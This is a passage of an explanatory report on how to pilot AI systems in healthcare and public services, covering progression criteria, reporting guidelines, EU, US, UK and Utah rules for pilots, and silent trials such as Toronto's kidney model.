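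The last column comes from a suggestion by a trial leader whom Mellor, Dutton and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *How are progression decisions made following external randomised pilot trials?* The trial leader wanted a column stating what the team would do for each colour, but found that word limits on funding applications left little room for one. The column is worth including because, without it, a team can simply carry on after an amber result.

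Researchers do not agree on what red means. In the original scheme it means stop. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, prefer to treat it as a major problem that needs urgent attention and may have no remedy. *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes*, which describes a British trial of steroids for sudden hearing loss, uses red in a similar way. It counts recruitment below 70 per cent of target, adherence below 70 per cent or a dropout rate above 10 per cent as red, but a red result leads to a discussion with the steering committee and the funder. This is reasonable for attendance, which a team can often improve. When the red result concerns harm to patients, the team should stop using the system before that discussion starts.

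The threshold for green can also be set too low. Herbert and colleagues describe a trial that expected 1.7 patients per site per month and would proceed without major modification at 75 per cent of that rate. They point out that it could then finish with too few patients. An AI pilot that accepts 75 per cent complete data has the same weakness, because a quarter of the data will still be missing in the trial, and the gaps may well come from one clinic or one kind of patient.

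A rate is more useful than a total for anything that accumulates over time. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* recommends recruitment targets per centre per month, because a total depends heavily on when each site opens. A planner can multiply the observed monthly rate by the sites and months available for the full trial and check whether the result is close to the number required.

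Some criteria do not need a number. Mellor and colleagues recommend combining figures with findings from interviews and with what staff say in passing, which they suggest recording in a running log of problems, attempted solutions and results. For the X-ray pilot, one useful criterion would be that the radiologists can say when they ought to override the software. A department could keep to the order in 95 per cent of sessions and still fail this test, and its high adherence would then make it more dangerous.

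### Setting criteria and keeping to them

Criteria protect against wishful thinking only if the team writes them down before it sees the results, and many teams do not. In their 2021 review, Mellor and colleagues excluded 251 publications because they found no explicit criteria in them. Of the remaining 160, only 12 reported who had chosen the criteria, and 116 gave no reason for any of them. For 22 of the 37 completed pilots, the earlier protocol or registration contained no criteria, and for another four it contained different ones. Some of these teams may have had criteria in an unpublished document. But Mellor and colleagues also found signs that some teams had added criteria after peer reviewers asked for them. By then, a team reporting results could choose targets it knew it had met.

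Mellor and colleagues interviewed 35 people who had worked on British pilots, and the answers suggest how weak criteria come about. Some said that going on to a full trial helps the lead researcher's career, which makes it tempting to set criteria that are easy to meet. One trial leader complained that other teams had copied his or her criteria into studies of completely different populations. Others pointed out that weak criteria can also hurt the researchers, who could spend the next five years struggling with a trial that should never have started.

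Missing a target rarely stops a team from planning a full trial. Of the 37 completed pilots in the review, 17 met all their criteria, but 30 teams reported that a full trial was feasible or that they intended to proceed. Four pilots met none of their criteria, and three of those four teams still considered a trial feasible with changes. These decisions may be reasonable, since 28 of the 30 teams planned to change the design, and finding out what to change is a main reason to run a pilot. Readers usually cannot tell whether the changes would fix the problem, because the pilot ended before anyone had tried them.

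It is also unclear how much the criteria influence the verdict. *Determining external randomised pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial* (Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell, 2023) reports a survey of pilot researchers covering 89 completed pilots. Where a pilot's publications gave criteria, 87 per cent of respondents called a full trial feasible, with or without changes, compared with 94 per cent where they gave none. The difference could be due to chance, and only 36 per cent of the people contacted replied. Most respondents with criteria found them very helpful, so criteria may be useful mainly because they make a team think early about what could go wrong. About a quarter of all 89 respondents thought a full trial feasible but did not intend to run one, often because there was no money or the lead researcher had moved on.

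Funders can influence whether applicants include criteria for going on to a full trial. According to *Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials*, 51 per cent of outline applications to one British programme between 2017 and 2019 included such criteria, compared with 73 per cent of full applications at the second stage. Some of that rise may reflect which applicants the programme invited back.

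The Los Angeles team could not have used its pilots as a strict test for going on to the trial, since the trial began at about the same time as one of them. Wilder and colleagues describe what they learned from the pilots but mention no thresholds for going on. The pilots clearly improved the system, but it is hard to say whether any result would have led the team to abandon the trial.

A team that wants to be held to its criteria should publish them in a dated document and let a group that includes people with no stake in the trial decide whether to go on. The team can still change a threshold during the pilot, as Mellor and colleagues allow, if it publishes the change and the reason. For example, a hospital could reasonably revise its target for usable images if it replaced its scanner in week three, but it shouldn't revise its attendance target just because attendance was low.

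### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two guidelines are especially relevant to writing up an AI pilot, and they are more useful if planners read them before the pilot starts. The first is Eldridge and colleagues' pilot-trial extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. It added an item on any criteria set beforehand for judging whether, or how, to proceed. Other items cover the reasoning behind the number of participants, any important changes made after the pilot began, and what the findings imply for the full trial, including proposed amendments. The extension also covers important unintended consequences as well as harms, which suits AI systems because much of what goes wrong with them inconveniences staff before it injures anyone.

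*CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) updated the main CONSORT checklist. The pilot extension dates from 2016 and follows the numbering of the 2010 version, so a team using both has to match up the items. The extension formally covers only pilots that assign participants at random, but most of its questions apply equally well to a single-site pilot with no comparison group.

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is specifically for early, small-scale clinical studies of AI systems that support decisions, whether or not the studies are randomised. It was developed through a two-round survey of experts and stakeholders. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Authors using it state the medical problem and current practice, the intended patients and users, how the system will fit into the path of care, and its expected effect.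 Its suggestions for the summary include the numbers of both patients and users, the main safety measures and the human factors studied. The number of users matters, as the three nurses illustrate, because readers of a report that gives 60 patients but omits the number of staff cannot tell how little the pilot tested the users.

Following either guideline won't make a badly planned pilot informative, and there is little general guidance on using AI at a working site. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, which searched the literature up to February 2026, reviewed 46 frameworks and found that 88 per cent were aimed at research use. Human oversight was the ethical principle they covered least, appearing in about a quarter of them.

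### Staged plans in Wisconsin, Tennessee and India

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, planned a two-phase test of an ambient note-taking tool, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the alpha phase, from late June to early October 2024, the team followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations at 12 clinics within the organisation. The typical clinician used the tool in about two-thirds of consultations. The beta phase was a randomised trial with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. Three groups would start using the tool at six-week intervals, and the main outcome was a questionnaire on professional fulfilment and burnout.

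The alpha phase exposed a fault that no test of the tool's prose would have found. The hospital's old note template displayed the diagnoses a clinician had entered for the visit, which reminded the clinician to document the evidence for them. The new notes did not display them, and the share of diagnosis codes with supporting evidence in the note fell from 79 to 35 per cent. Staff introduced a new template on 20 July, less than four weeks into the phase, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. If the hospital had gone straight to the trial, the fault would have affected the trial's first group of clinicians, and changing the template partway through would have made the results harder to interpret.

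The phase also showed that the hospital's way of checking diagnoses would not scale. Professional coders spent 598 hours reviewing diagnoses for the 20 clinicians, so the team built a language-model screen to pick out the notes that most needed human review. The team also used the alpha data to set a lower limit of 48 per cent for normal use of the tool, which then guided how it allocated licences and monitored the trial. That limit is a useful alarm, but it is not a progression criterion, because it did not determine whether the trial should go ahead.

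The hospital calculated the size of the trial from questionnaire answers that 1,091 of its clinicians gave in 2023. These gave a far better estimate of how much scores vary than data from the 20 clinicians would have. Existing records are often the best source for this estimate, and using them lets a team focus the pilot on finding problems.

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, the early stages served more to decide whether to go on. *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial* (Walsh, 2025) describes two trials of risk models there, one for suicide prevention and one for blood clots in hospital patients. Both required silent testing first, without clinical use, and a decision, based on clinical benchmarks, on whether to proceed. Before the clot model's trial began in September 2025, silent testing led the team to rework some of the model's inputs to prevent a failure. Testing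 silently first suits a model whose errors could be grave and whose predictions the team can compare with what later happens to patients. It would have helped less with the Wisconsin tool, because part of the problem was what clinicians did after the template changed.

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, moved to large numbers much sooner. It sends recorded health messages by telephone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and ARMMAN has too few health workers to ring them all. Researchers including Milind Tambe, who had also worked on the Los Angeles programme, built a system that chooses whom to ring each week. They first used past call records to estimate how women's listening changed with and without a call from a health worker. In a field study reported in 2022, Aditya Mate and colleagues followed 23,003 women in three groups for seven weeks. The system chose whom to ring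 in the first group, health workers rang women in a fixed rotation in the second, and the third received no calls from health workers. The system reduced the loss of listeners by about 30 per cent, and ARMMAN took it into routine use the same year.

A study of that size was practical because the telephone system already logged how long each woman listened. Nobody had to persuade participants to attend a training session or trace them for a follow-up survey, and a call to the wrong woman wasted only a few minutes of a health worker's time. In Wisconsin, by contrast, an error went into a patient's medical record, and in Los Angeles the researchers had to collect most of their data face to face. However, the ARMMAN study measured only listening, which is a step towards better health for a mother and her baby.

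## Law, consent and approval for pilots in public services

A pilot with a willing site, enough participants and sensible progression criteria can still be unlawful. Before using the AI system on a real case, a public body needs the legal power to do so and to use the person's records. It also needs approval from whoever has the legal authority to give it, a way to tell people about the pilot and correct its mistakes, and an agreement with the supplier about who is responsible for those mistakes. Arranging this can take months, and legal requirements may affect how long the pilot runs, whom it includes and what staff may do with the system's output.

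### Testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets conditions for testing a high-risk AI system on real cases before it goes on the market or into service. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets essential public services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the article to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, whose own testing rules still apply.

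The provider, meaning the body that develops the system or puts its own name to it, must apply for approval. A city that built its own welfare model would apply itself, while a hospital buying X-ray software would normally leave the application to the manufacturer and sign an agreement dividing the responsibilities. The provider sends the national market surveillance authority a plan covering the test's aims, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The provider must also register the test and obtain any ethical review that other laws require.

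A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. There is no limit on the number of people. The time limit matters most at small sites. The hospital with 20 chest X-rays a week needs about seven months to reach 600, so it would have to justify an extension, accept a smaller pilot or bring in a second hospital.

Participants must give informed consent in advance. Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act (2024), the provider must first explain clearly what the test is for, what inconvenience it may cause, how it will work and how long it should last. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the provider to delete their data. If half of those invited agree, a team that needs 60 participants has to invite 120, plus a few more to allow for withdrawals.

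Consent is harder to arrange when cases compete for the same staff. In the X-ray pilot, a patient who refused to take part could still wait longer because the software had moved another patient's film ahead. The hospital could avoid this by setting aside time to read the films of patients who refused, in the ordinary order.

Staff must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. A radiologist can ignore a ranking and go back to the ordinary queue. A welfare office cannot undo an eviction by later repaying the money it withheld, so a caseworker should check each flag before any payment stops. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and fix the problem at once, suspend the test until the problem is fixed, or end the test. The provider is also liable for any damage under the ordinary liability laws.

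The 2026 amendment also changed the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for access to essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which developers test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities.

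The delay seems to create an odd incentive to skip testing under Article 60. Until December 2027, a welfare office that puts a new system into use without such testing does not face the Act's high-risk duties, while one that tests it under Article 60 takes on a deadline, an approval process and a consent requirement. Data-protection and equality law apply to both. An office that expects to run a full trial in 2028 would still benefit from following Article 60 now, because it would learn early whether enough people consent.

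### The American exemption for pilots

Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to public services. Systems that assess eligibility for benefits or look for fraud in public services normally count as high-impact. The agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment that an uninvolved colleague reviews, monitor the system, train its operators and, when appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. Much of this carries over from the Biden administration's rules, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using high-impact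 systems that do not meet the minimum practices.

Pilots are exempt on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- People can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency follows the minimum practices "where practicable".

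The memorandum's rules for pilots are much looser than Article 60. They set no figure for scale or duration, so an agency could describe a pilot as limited whether it covered 60 applicants in one office or 60,000 in one state. The agency also approves its own pilot, whereas a European provider has to apply to an outside authority. And an agency testing a fraud screen could argue that it can't offer an opt-out because all the fraudsters would take it. A careful agency can make up for some of this looseness by writing a maximum number of cases and an end date into the certification. Human review and appeals are also fairly easy to provide for a few dozen people, so it would be hard to claim they were impracticable. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a city or state has to look to its own law.

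### Britain's AI Airlock

British departments can use the Treasury's Magenta Book, the government's general guide to evaluation, and its supplement on AI to help design a study. Permission to run the study depends on data-protection law and the law governing the service, not on either document.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also runs a sandbox for medical devices, the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) says that the first phase accepted five of 40 applicants, four of whom finished. They tested their products in expert workshops, on computers and in hospitals, but nobody used the outputs to make decisions about patients. The hospital tests were therefore closer to silent trials than to pilots, despite the programme's name. The MHRA was looking for gaps in its rules and did not assess whether the products met them, so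 a hospital should not treat a place in the Airlock as approval.

One of these tests still found a possible problem with users. Newton's Tree, which makes a monitoring dashboard, had four readers at each of two sites, in Leeds and Glasgow, interpret chest X-rays with AI suggestions. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds, which may mean that the Glasgow readers were starting to rely on it too much. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four in Leeds had over ten years' experience, and they worked office hours. The analysis was interim, and with so few readers, one person could account for much of the difference. But a hospital that piloted the software only with experienced staff in the daytime would probably have missed the problem.

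The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock had seven products, four of which went through workshops only. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a safeguard to stop users from manipulating TORTUS, a tool that drafts clinical notes, into doing things outside its purpose. The safeguard worked well in computer tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool. The report also says that the share of real notes with out-of-scope content fell from about 39 to 20 per cent when safeguards were active. These findings are hard to reconcile unless another safeguard caused most of the fall.

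According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, a third phase opened in October 2026 with several years of funding and room for longer tests. Participants in the first phase had complained that they had too little time to explore their problems fully.

### Utah's staged approvals

Utah has let AI act on real patients' prescriptions through a regulatory sandbox, in which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under a written agreement. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state waived laws that would have kept AI from handling prescriptions, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

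One agreement is with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew certain riskier kinds of drug, and it must pass the patient to a human clinician if, for example, it detects suicidal thoughts or the patient asks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets these stages:

| Stage | When a physician reviews the case | Condition for moving on |
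|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% agreement |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards | Over 99% agreement |
| Later requests | Afterwards, for a random sample each month | None |

To pass the first stage, the system can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. This test screens for common errors fairly well, though a system with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would still pass about one time in eight. It is weak at detecting rare and serious errors. Even if none of the 250 renewals would have harmed anyone, the true rate of harmful renewals could be as high as 1.2 per cent. If the second stage also finds none, that limit falls to about 0.24 per cent, but the physician reviews those prescriptions only after they have gone out.

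Agreement between the physician and the software is also an imperfect measure of safety. A physician who has approved 200 renewals in a row may look less closely at the next one, and if neither the physician nor the software sees the patient's full record, both can be wrong in the same way. The state office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to existing health records for its other prescription pilot, with the company Doctronic.

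That pilot began in January 2026 under a 12-month agreement and covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Counting by class is sensible because blood-pressure tablets could fill most of a single quota for all drugs, and a rarer drug could then reach the next stage with hardly any review.

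At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 99 and 91 per cent figures may measure different things, the sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Even so, they disagreed with nearly one recommendation in ten, which is a good reason to have physicians check recommendations before the pharmacy acts on them. The state has since started an independent review, and in October 2026 it announced more pilots and outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

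### People who cannot refuse

A patient in Utah can renew a prescription through a doctor instead of the AI system, and a hospital patient can usually decline a study and still get treatment. But someone applying for a benefit has no other office to go to, and the office has a duty to check claims. If the office asks for permission to screen the claim with AI, the applicant may well suspect that refusing will count against them. Under EU data-protection law, consent given to a public authority is considered doubtful because of this imbalance of power.

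Even if the office makes refusal safe and a caseworker handles the claims of those who refuse in the usual way, the applicants who consent may not be representative. Say that 50 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error, a base rate of 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of applicants without an error consent, but only 40 per cent of those with one do, the pilot includes 780 applications with 20 errors, and the base rate falls to 2.6 per cent. A larger share of the model's flags will then be false alarms, so it will look worse at finding errors than it would if it screened everyone. People who have been treated badly by officials may also refuse more often, and the pilot would then reveal little about how the model affects them.

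Article 60 makes an exception to consent only for law enforcement, where seeking consent would prevent the test. The test must then have no negative effect on the people in it, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. A welfare office checking claims would not usually count as law enforcement. It could still apply the rule against negative effects to its own pilot, for instance by using the model only to find people who are receiving too little. The office could start testing a fraud screen with a silent trial on people who have not consented, but it would still need a lawful basis for using their records.

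Some public bodies consult representatives when they cannot ask everyone. Consultation can expose problems early, as the advisory board in Los Angeles may have done, but it is not the same as consent. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare-screening pilot even though the city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had objected. An office that overrules these representatives should at least publish its reasons before the pilot starts.

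### Should small pilots have lighter rules?

There is a reasonable case for letting a pilot start before it meets every requirement. If a model wrongly flags 2 per cent of people, that is about one person in a pilot of 60 and 1,000 in a service with 50,000 users. An agency that must meet every requirement first may never run the small test that would show its staff ignore the output, or it may decide after so much paperwork to start with everyone. The existing process also leads to mistakes, and patients can go without medicine while they wait for a doctor to renew a prescription.

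One objection is that a pilot on real people is already a deployment, because anyone it wrongs loses as much as they would in a full deployment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar complaint about Doctronic. The board wrote that the state had not consulted it and was potentially putting citizens at risk, and recommended suspending the programme immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that in the first phase a licensed physician approved every prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That is a good answer for that phase if the physicians really check, but it doesn't cover a later phase in which they check afterwards or check only a sample.

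EU law partly supports the objection. Testing a system counts as putting it into service unless the test meets all the conditions, including consent. Once the high-risk rules apply, a welfare office that tests a fraud screen on applicants without their consent will therefore have the same duties as one that uses it on everybody.

The better compromise is to relax the requirements that depend on scale and keep the ones that protect each person. An agency can hardly show before a pilot that a system's benefits justify its cost across a whole country, and it should not have to. It can tell 60 people what is happening, have someone check each adverse decision before it takes effect, and correct mistakes within days. The approval should also set a maximum number of cases and an end date, so that the agency cannot keep the system in use for years as a pilot. After that date, staff should return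 to the ordinary process until someone has decided what to do next.

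## Running the system on live data without acting on it

Once a hospital or public office has the right to use live records, it can start with a silent trial, as Amsterdam did before its welfare-screening pilot. A silent trial can expose faults in the connection between the system and the site, which tests on stored data usually miss.

Permission is also easier to get for a silent trial than for a pilot, because the predictions don't influence care. Canadian research rules, for example, normally require patients' explicit consent, but they allow an exception if the study will not worsen anyone's care, poses no more than minimal risk, and asking for consent would harm the study. *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a legal scholar's view that research on the live use of a cardiac-arrest predictor would still need consent, because its predictions would influence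 care.

### Setting up a silent trial

The hospital with the chest X-ray software would first connect it to the feed it would use in live operation, so that films arrive straight from the scanners rather than from a cleaned-up export. The software should receive only information that exists at the moment of prediction, which is easy to get wrong with stored records. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which tenants facing eviction would become homeless. One strong signal was whether the county had a recorded age for the tenant or only an estimate. Social services updated that field when they saw someone, so a recorded age could mean that the tenant had gone for help after the supposed prediction date. A live run rules out this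 kind of leak because the later records do not exist yet. It can also reveal that developers chose their stored cases using facts nobody could have known at the time, a fault that *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes as common.

Next, the hospital locks the model version, the code that prepares its inputs and the threshold for flagging a film. If the developer changes any of these midway, the results before and after the change come from different systems. The hospital should log every input, output, time and version number, as the imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) does.

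The log should also record failures. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software they installed at three institutions to run silent trials on pathology slides. They point out that the system may never find an eligible case, a slide may be missing, a job may crash, or a result may arrive too late to be useful. An accuracy figure calculated from completed cases would hide all of these failures, along with any images too poor to grade.

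The system's output is stored where the treating staff cannot open it. The true outcomes have to come from a source other than the model. For the X-ray software, that source is a confirmed diagnosis, which may come months later. Sometimes no record shows whether the model was right. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned six-month silent trial of a model that warns of deterioration in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit. An alarm there might look false because staff saw the child getting worse and treated them in time. Trainee doctors in the trial therefore go to the bedside and record their own estimate of the risk before they see the model's.

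How long the trial should run depends on the number of outcomes. If the X-ray software catches about 90 per cent of cancers, the hospital needs about 35 confirmed cancers to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. With 100 films a week, one of which shows a cancer, that takes about eight months. A silent trial can usually run for that long because it needs little staff time once the connection works. The hospital should then compare results by age, sex, scanner and shift, though some of these groups will probably have very few cancers.

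Before looking at any results, the team should write down what would block live use. For the X-ray software, this could be an unexplained failure of the feed, a group of patients whose cancers it misses more often, or rankings that arrive after the radiologist has read the film. The list should also cover the number of false alarms. The Toronto unit in the report by Nunnelley and colleagues has about 100 cardiac arrests a year. Scoring 30 beds every five minutes produces over three million scores a year, so even if 1 per cent were false alarms, staff would get about 30,000 a year, or 300 for every arrest. The developers broadened the model to predict deterioration in general, partly for this reason.

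### The Toronto kidney model

Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. It often goes away, but some children need surgery, and finding out which ones can involve repeated scans, needles, catheters and radiation. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model was meant to use ultrasound images to identify which children would need surgery.

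The main measure of the model's performance was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks an affected kidney above an unaffected one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The stored data consisted of 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and the model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of them. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, it scored 0.50 on 523 scans from 150 children.

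| Test | Scans | AUROC | Affected kidneys flagged | Unaffected kidneys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans, with age and side of the body added | 523 | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans, re-saved as JPEG files, with age and side | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model, with age and side | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

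The original model flagged every kidney, including all 387 scans of kidneys that did not need surgery. The reported confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave nearly every scan the same score, since random scores on this many scans would have given an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.56. If so, a chart of the first week's scores would have revealed the problem long before anyone knew which children needed surgery.

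The team first suspected that a difference in the patients was the cause. Children in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The team then noticed that the stored images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the same preparation steps was not enough, but when the team also saved them as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. Kwong and colleagues do not establish why the format mattered so much.

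Testing on stored data could not have revealed this fault, because the test images came from the same archive as the training images and had the same format, which was not PNG. An engineer might have caught it in a short feasibility check by running a few dozen images from the live feed through the model and looking at the scores.

The team had used the same scans to find the fault, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. It therefore retrained the model on the combined old and new data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them, so those two additions were unnecessary. The retraining and differences between the two groups of children may each account for some of the improvement over 0.85.

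The final model, at the threshold the team used, would have flagged about 73 of the 75 affected scans and about 290 of the 636 unaffected ones, so four in five flags would have been false alarms. The team also counted repeat scans of the same child as independent, which makes the figures look more precise than they are.

The subgroup results are even weaker evidence. The model caught over 90 per cent of affected kidneys in every group that had any, which Kwong and colleagues take as support for its safety. But only six of the affected scans were of girls. As in the X-ray pilot, six cases without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 39 per cent. Only one affected scan was of a child with swelling on both sides.

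### A smaller drop at Great Ormond Street

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a more ambiguous result than a fall from 0.90 to 0.50. The paper's model predicts on admission whether a child with a heart condition will stay for up to three days or for longer. From January to June 2024, it ran on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them.

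The model was right 88 per cent of the time on stored data but only about 78 per cent of the time on live data, so its error rate nearly doubled. Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the earlier ones, which understates the drop. A different mix of short and long stays does not explain it, because the model got worse at recognising both. The share it identified correctly fell from 79 to 70 per cent for short stays and from 91 to 82 per cent for long stays.

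One possible cause is the timing of the diagnosis codes. When preparing the stored data, the team assumed that the codes were available on the first day, because many children arrive with a diagnosis from another hospital. If staff entered some codes later, the test on stored data was easier than the real task. The children admitted in 2024 may also have differed from those in the 2021–2023 training data. Accuracy of 78 per cent may still be good enough for planning beds.

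### The 2026 review and the CANAIRI proposals

Silent trials have no agreed standard. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of flags that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against clinical findings established at the site, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how people would work with the system, or to consulting patients and staff.

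These 75 studies may also give too favourable a picture. Melissa McCradden, who previously worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" on Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* page, and teams have little incentive to write up a model they abandoned at that stage.

McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group developing guidance by consensus. The group's paper *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals could use the silent period for much more than measuring accuracy. They could choose risk thresholds, test how the system fits into daily work, check whether it is fair to local patients and ask those patients what they think. CANAIRI calls this wider exercise a "translational trial", which also covers law, costs and environmental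 effects. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

Some of this work takes few resources, such as the questionnaire the kidney team gave to families. Of the 44 who responded, 68 per cent supported using AI in their child's care. Those who did not were worried about losing contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about AI. But a small hospital could hardly study everything on CANAIRI's list for every product it buys. A mandatory silent trial would be more realistic if it covered only the live feed, a locked version of the tool, true outcomes and the main subgroups. The rules should also allow for tools that a silent trial would test poorly, such as Wisconsin's note-taking tool. McCradden also worked on the kidney study and the intensive-care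 protocol, so some of the best-known evidence for silent trials comes from people campaigning for them.

### Predictions that nobody acts on

A silent trial doesn't show what people will do with the output. It could show that the X-ray software would have moved a cancer from fortieth in the queue to third, but not whether the radiologist would have followed that order. A silent run of HEALER in Los Angeles would not have shown that many of the chosen peer leaders would miss the training. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) likewise treats silent running as a test of delays, missing data and coverage, and calls for a separate comparative study of benefits.

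Great Ormond Street followed its silent deployment with a small pilot in intensive care. For each of 25 new cases, clinicians saw a predicted length of stay and three similar past patients. They rated the usefulness of the past cases at 4.2 out of 10 on average. Rigny and colleagues argue that a middling score is a good sign, because a very high one would mean the tool was showing clinicians what they already knew. The score could also mean that clinicians did not find the past cases very useful, which the silent deployment could not have revealed.

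Practical faults can also go unnoticed until someone needs the system's answer. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that observers found many clinicians were using slow systems, so the feedback arrived too late. Testing before the launch had missed this problem. A silent trial should therefore measure how long the result takes to reach the clinician's screen, not just the server. Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who did not have it, which let the company compare visits where an alert appeared with visits where one would have appeared.

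That comparison is valuable because accuracy is harder to measure once people act on predictions. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent a cardiac arrest, the warning looks like a false alarm. Liley (2024) discusses this effect and the ethics of one remedy, withholding risk scores from some patients. The kidney model could instead seem more accurate than it is. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as affected if the child had surgery, so a prediction that led surgeons to operate would appear correct.

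Keeping predictions from the people who could act on them also raises an ethical problem. An evaluator may see a warning about a patient whose doctors have noticed nothing. Speaking up might save the patient, but the model is untested, and acting on the first kidney trial's warnings would have meant following up on every child in it. The trainees in the intensive-care protocol are not responsible for the patients' care while they take part. This helps keep the trial silent, but a trainee at the bedside of a child who looks ill still has to decide whether to tell someone.

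One workable rule is that evaluators act only on what they can see independently of the model's score. If a radiologist reviewing the X-ray software's output sees a tumour on the film, she should report it as she would any missed finding. If the score is high but she sees nothing to support it, the score stays in the log. The plan should name the person she calls, and the team should report how often she made such calls.

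Hiding the output from everyone until the outcomes are known spares the staff this dilemma, but it does not help the people on the list. In September 2022 the Allegheny County model selected 100 tenants. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, compared with about 2 per cent of all tenants facing eviction. Seventeen of the 22 had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it. The county could have contacted them, but in September nobody knew how accurate the list was, and because money was limited, helping everyone on it could have meant turning other people away. Vajiac and colleagues planned to run a randomised trial next. To avoid denying help to people who would otherwise have received it, they were considering a comparison group of eligible tenants who happened to call when the money had run out.

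## Testing whether the data can be collected

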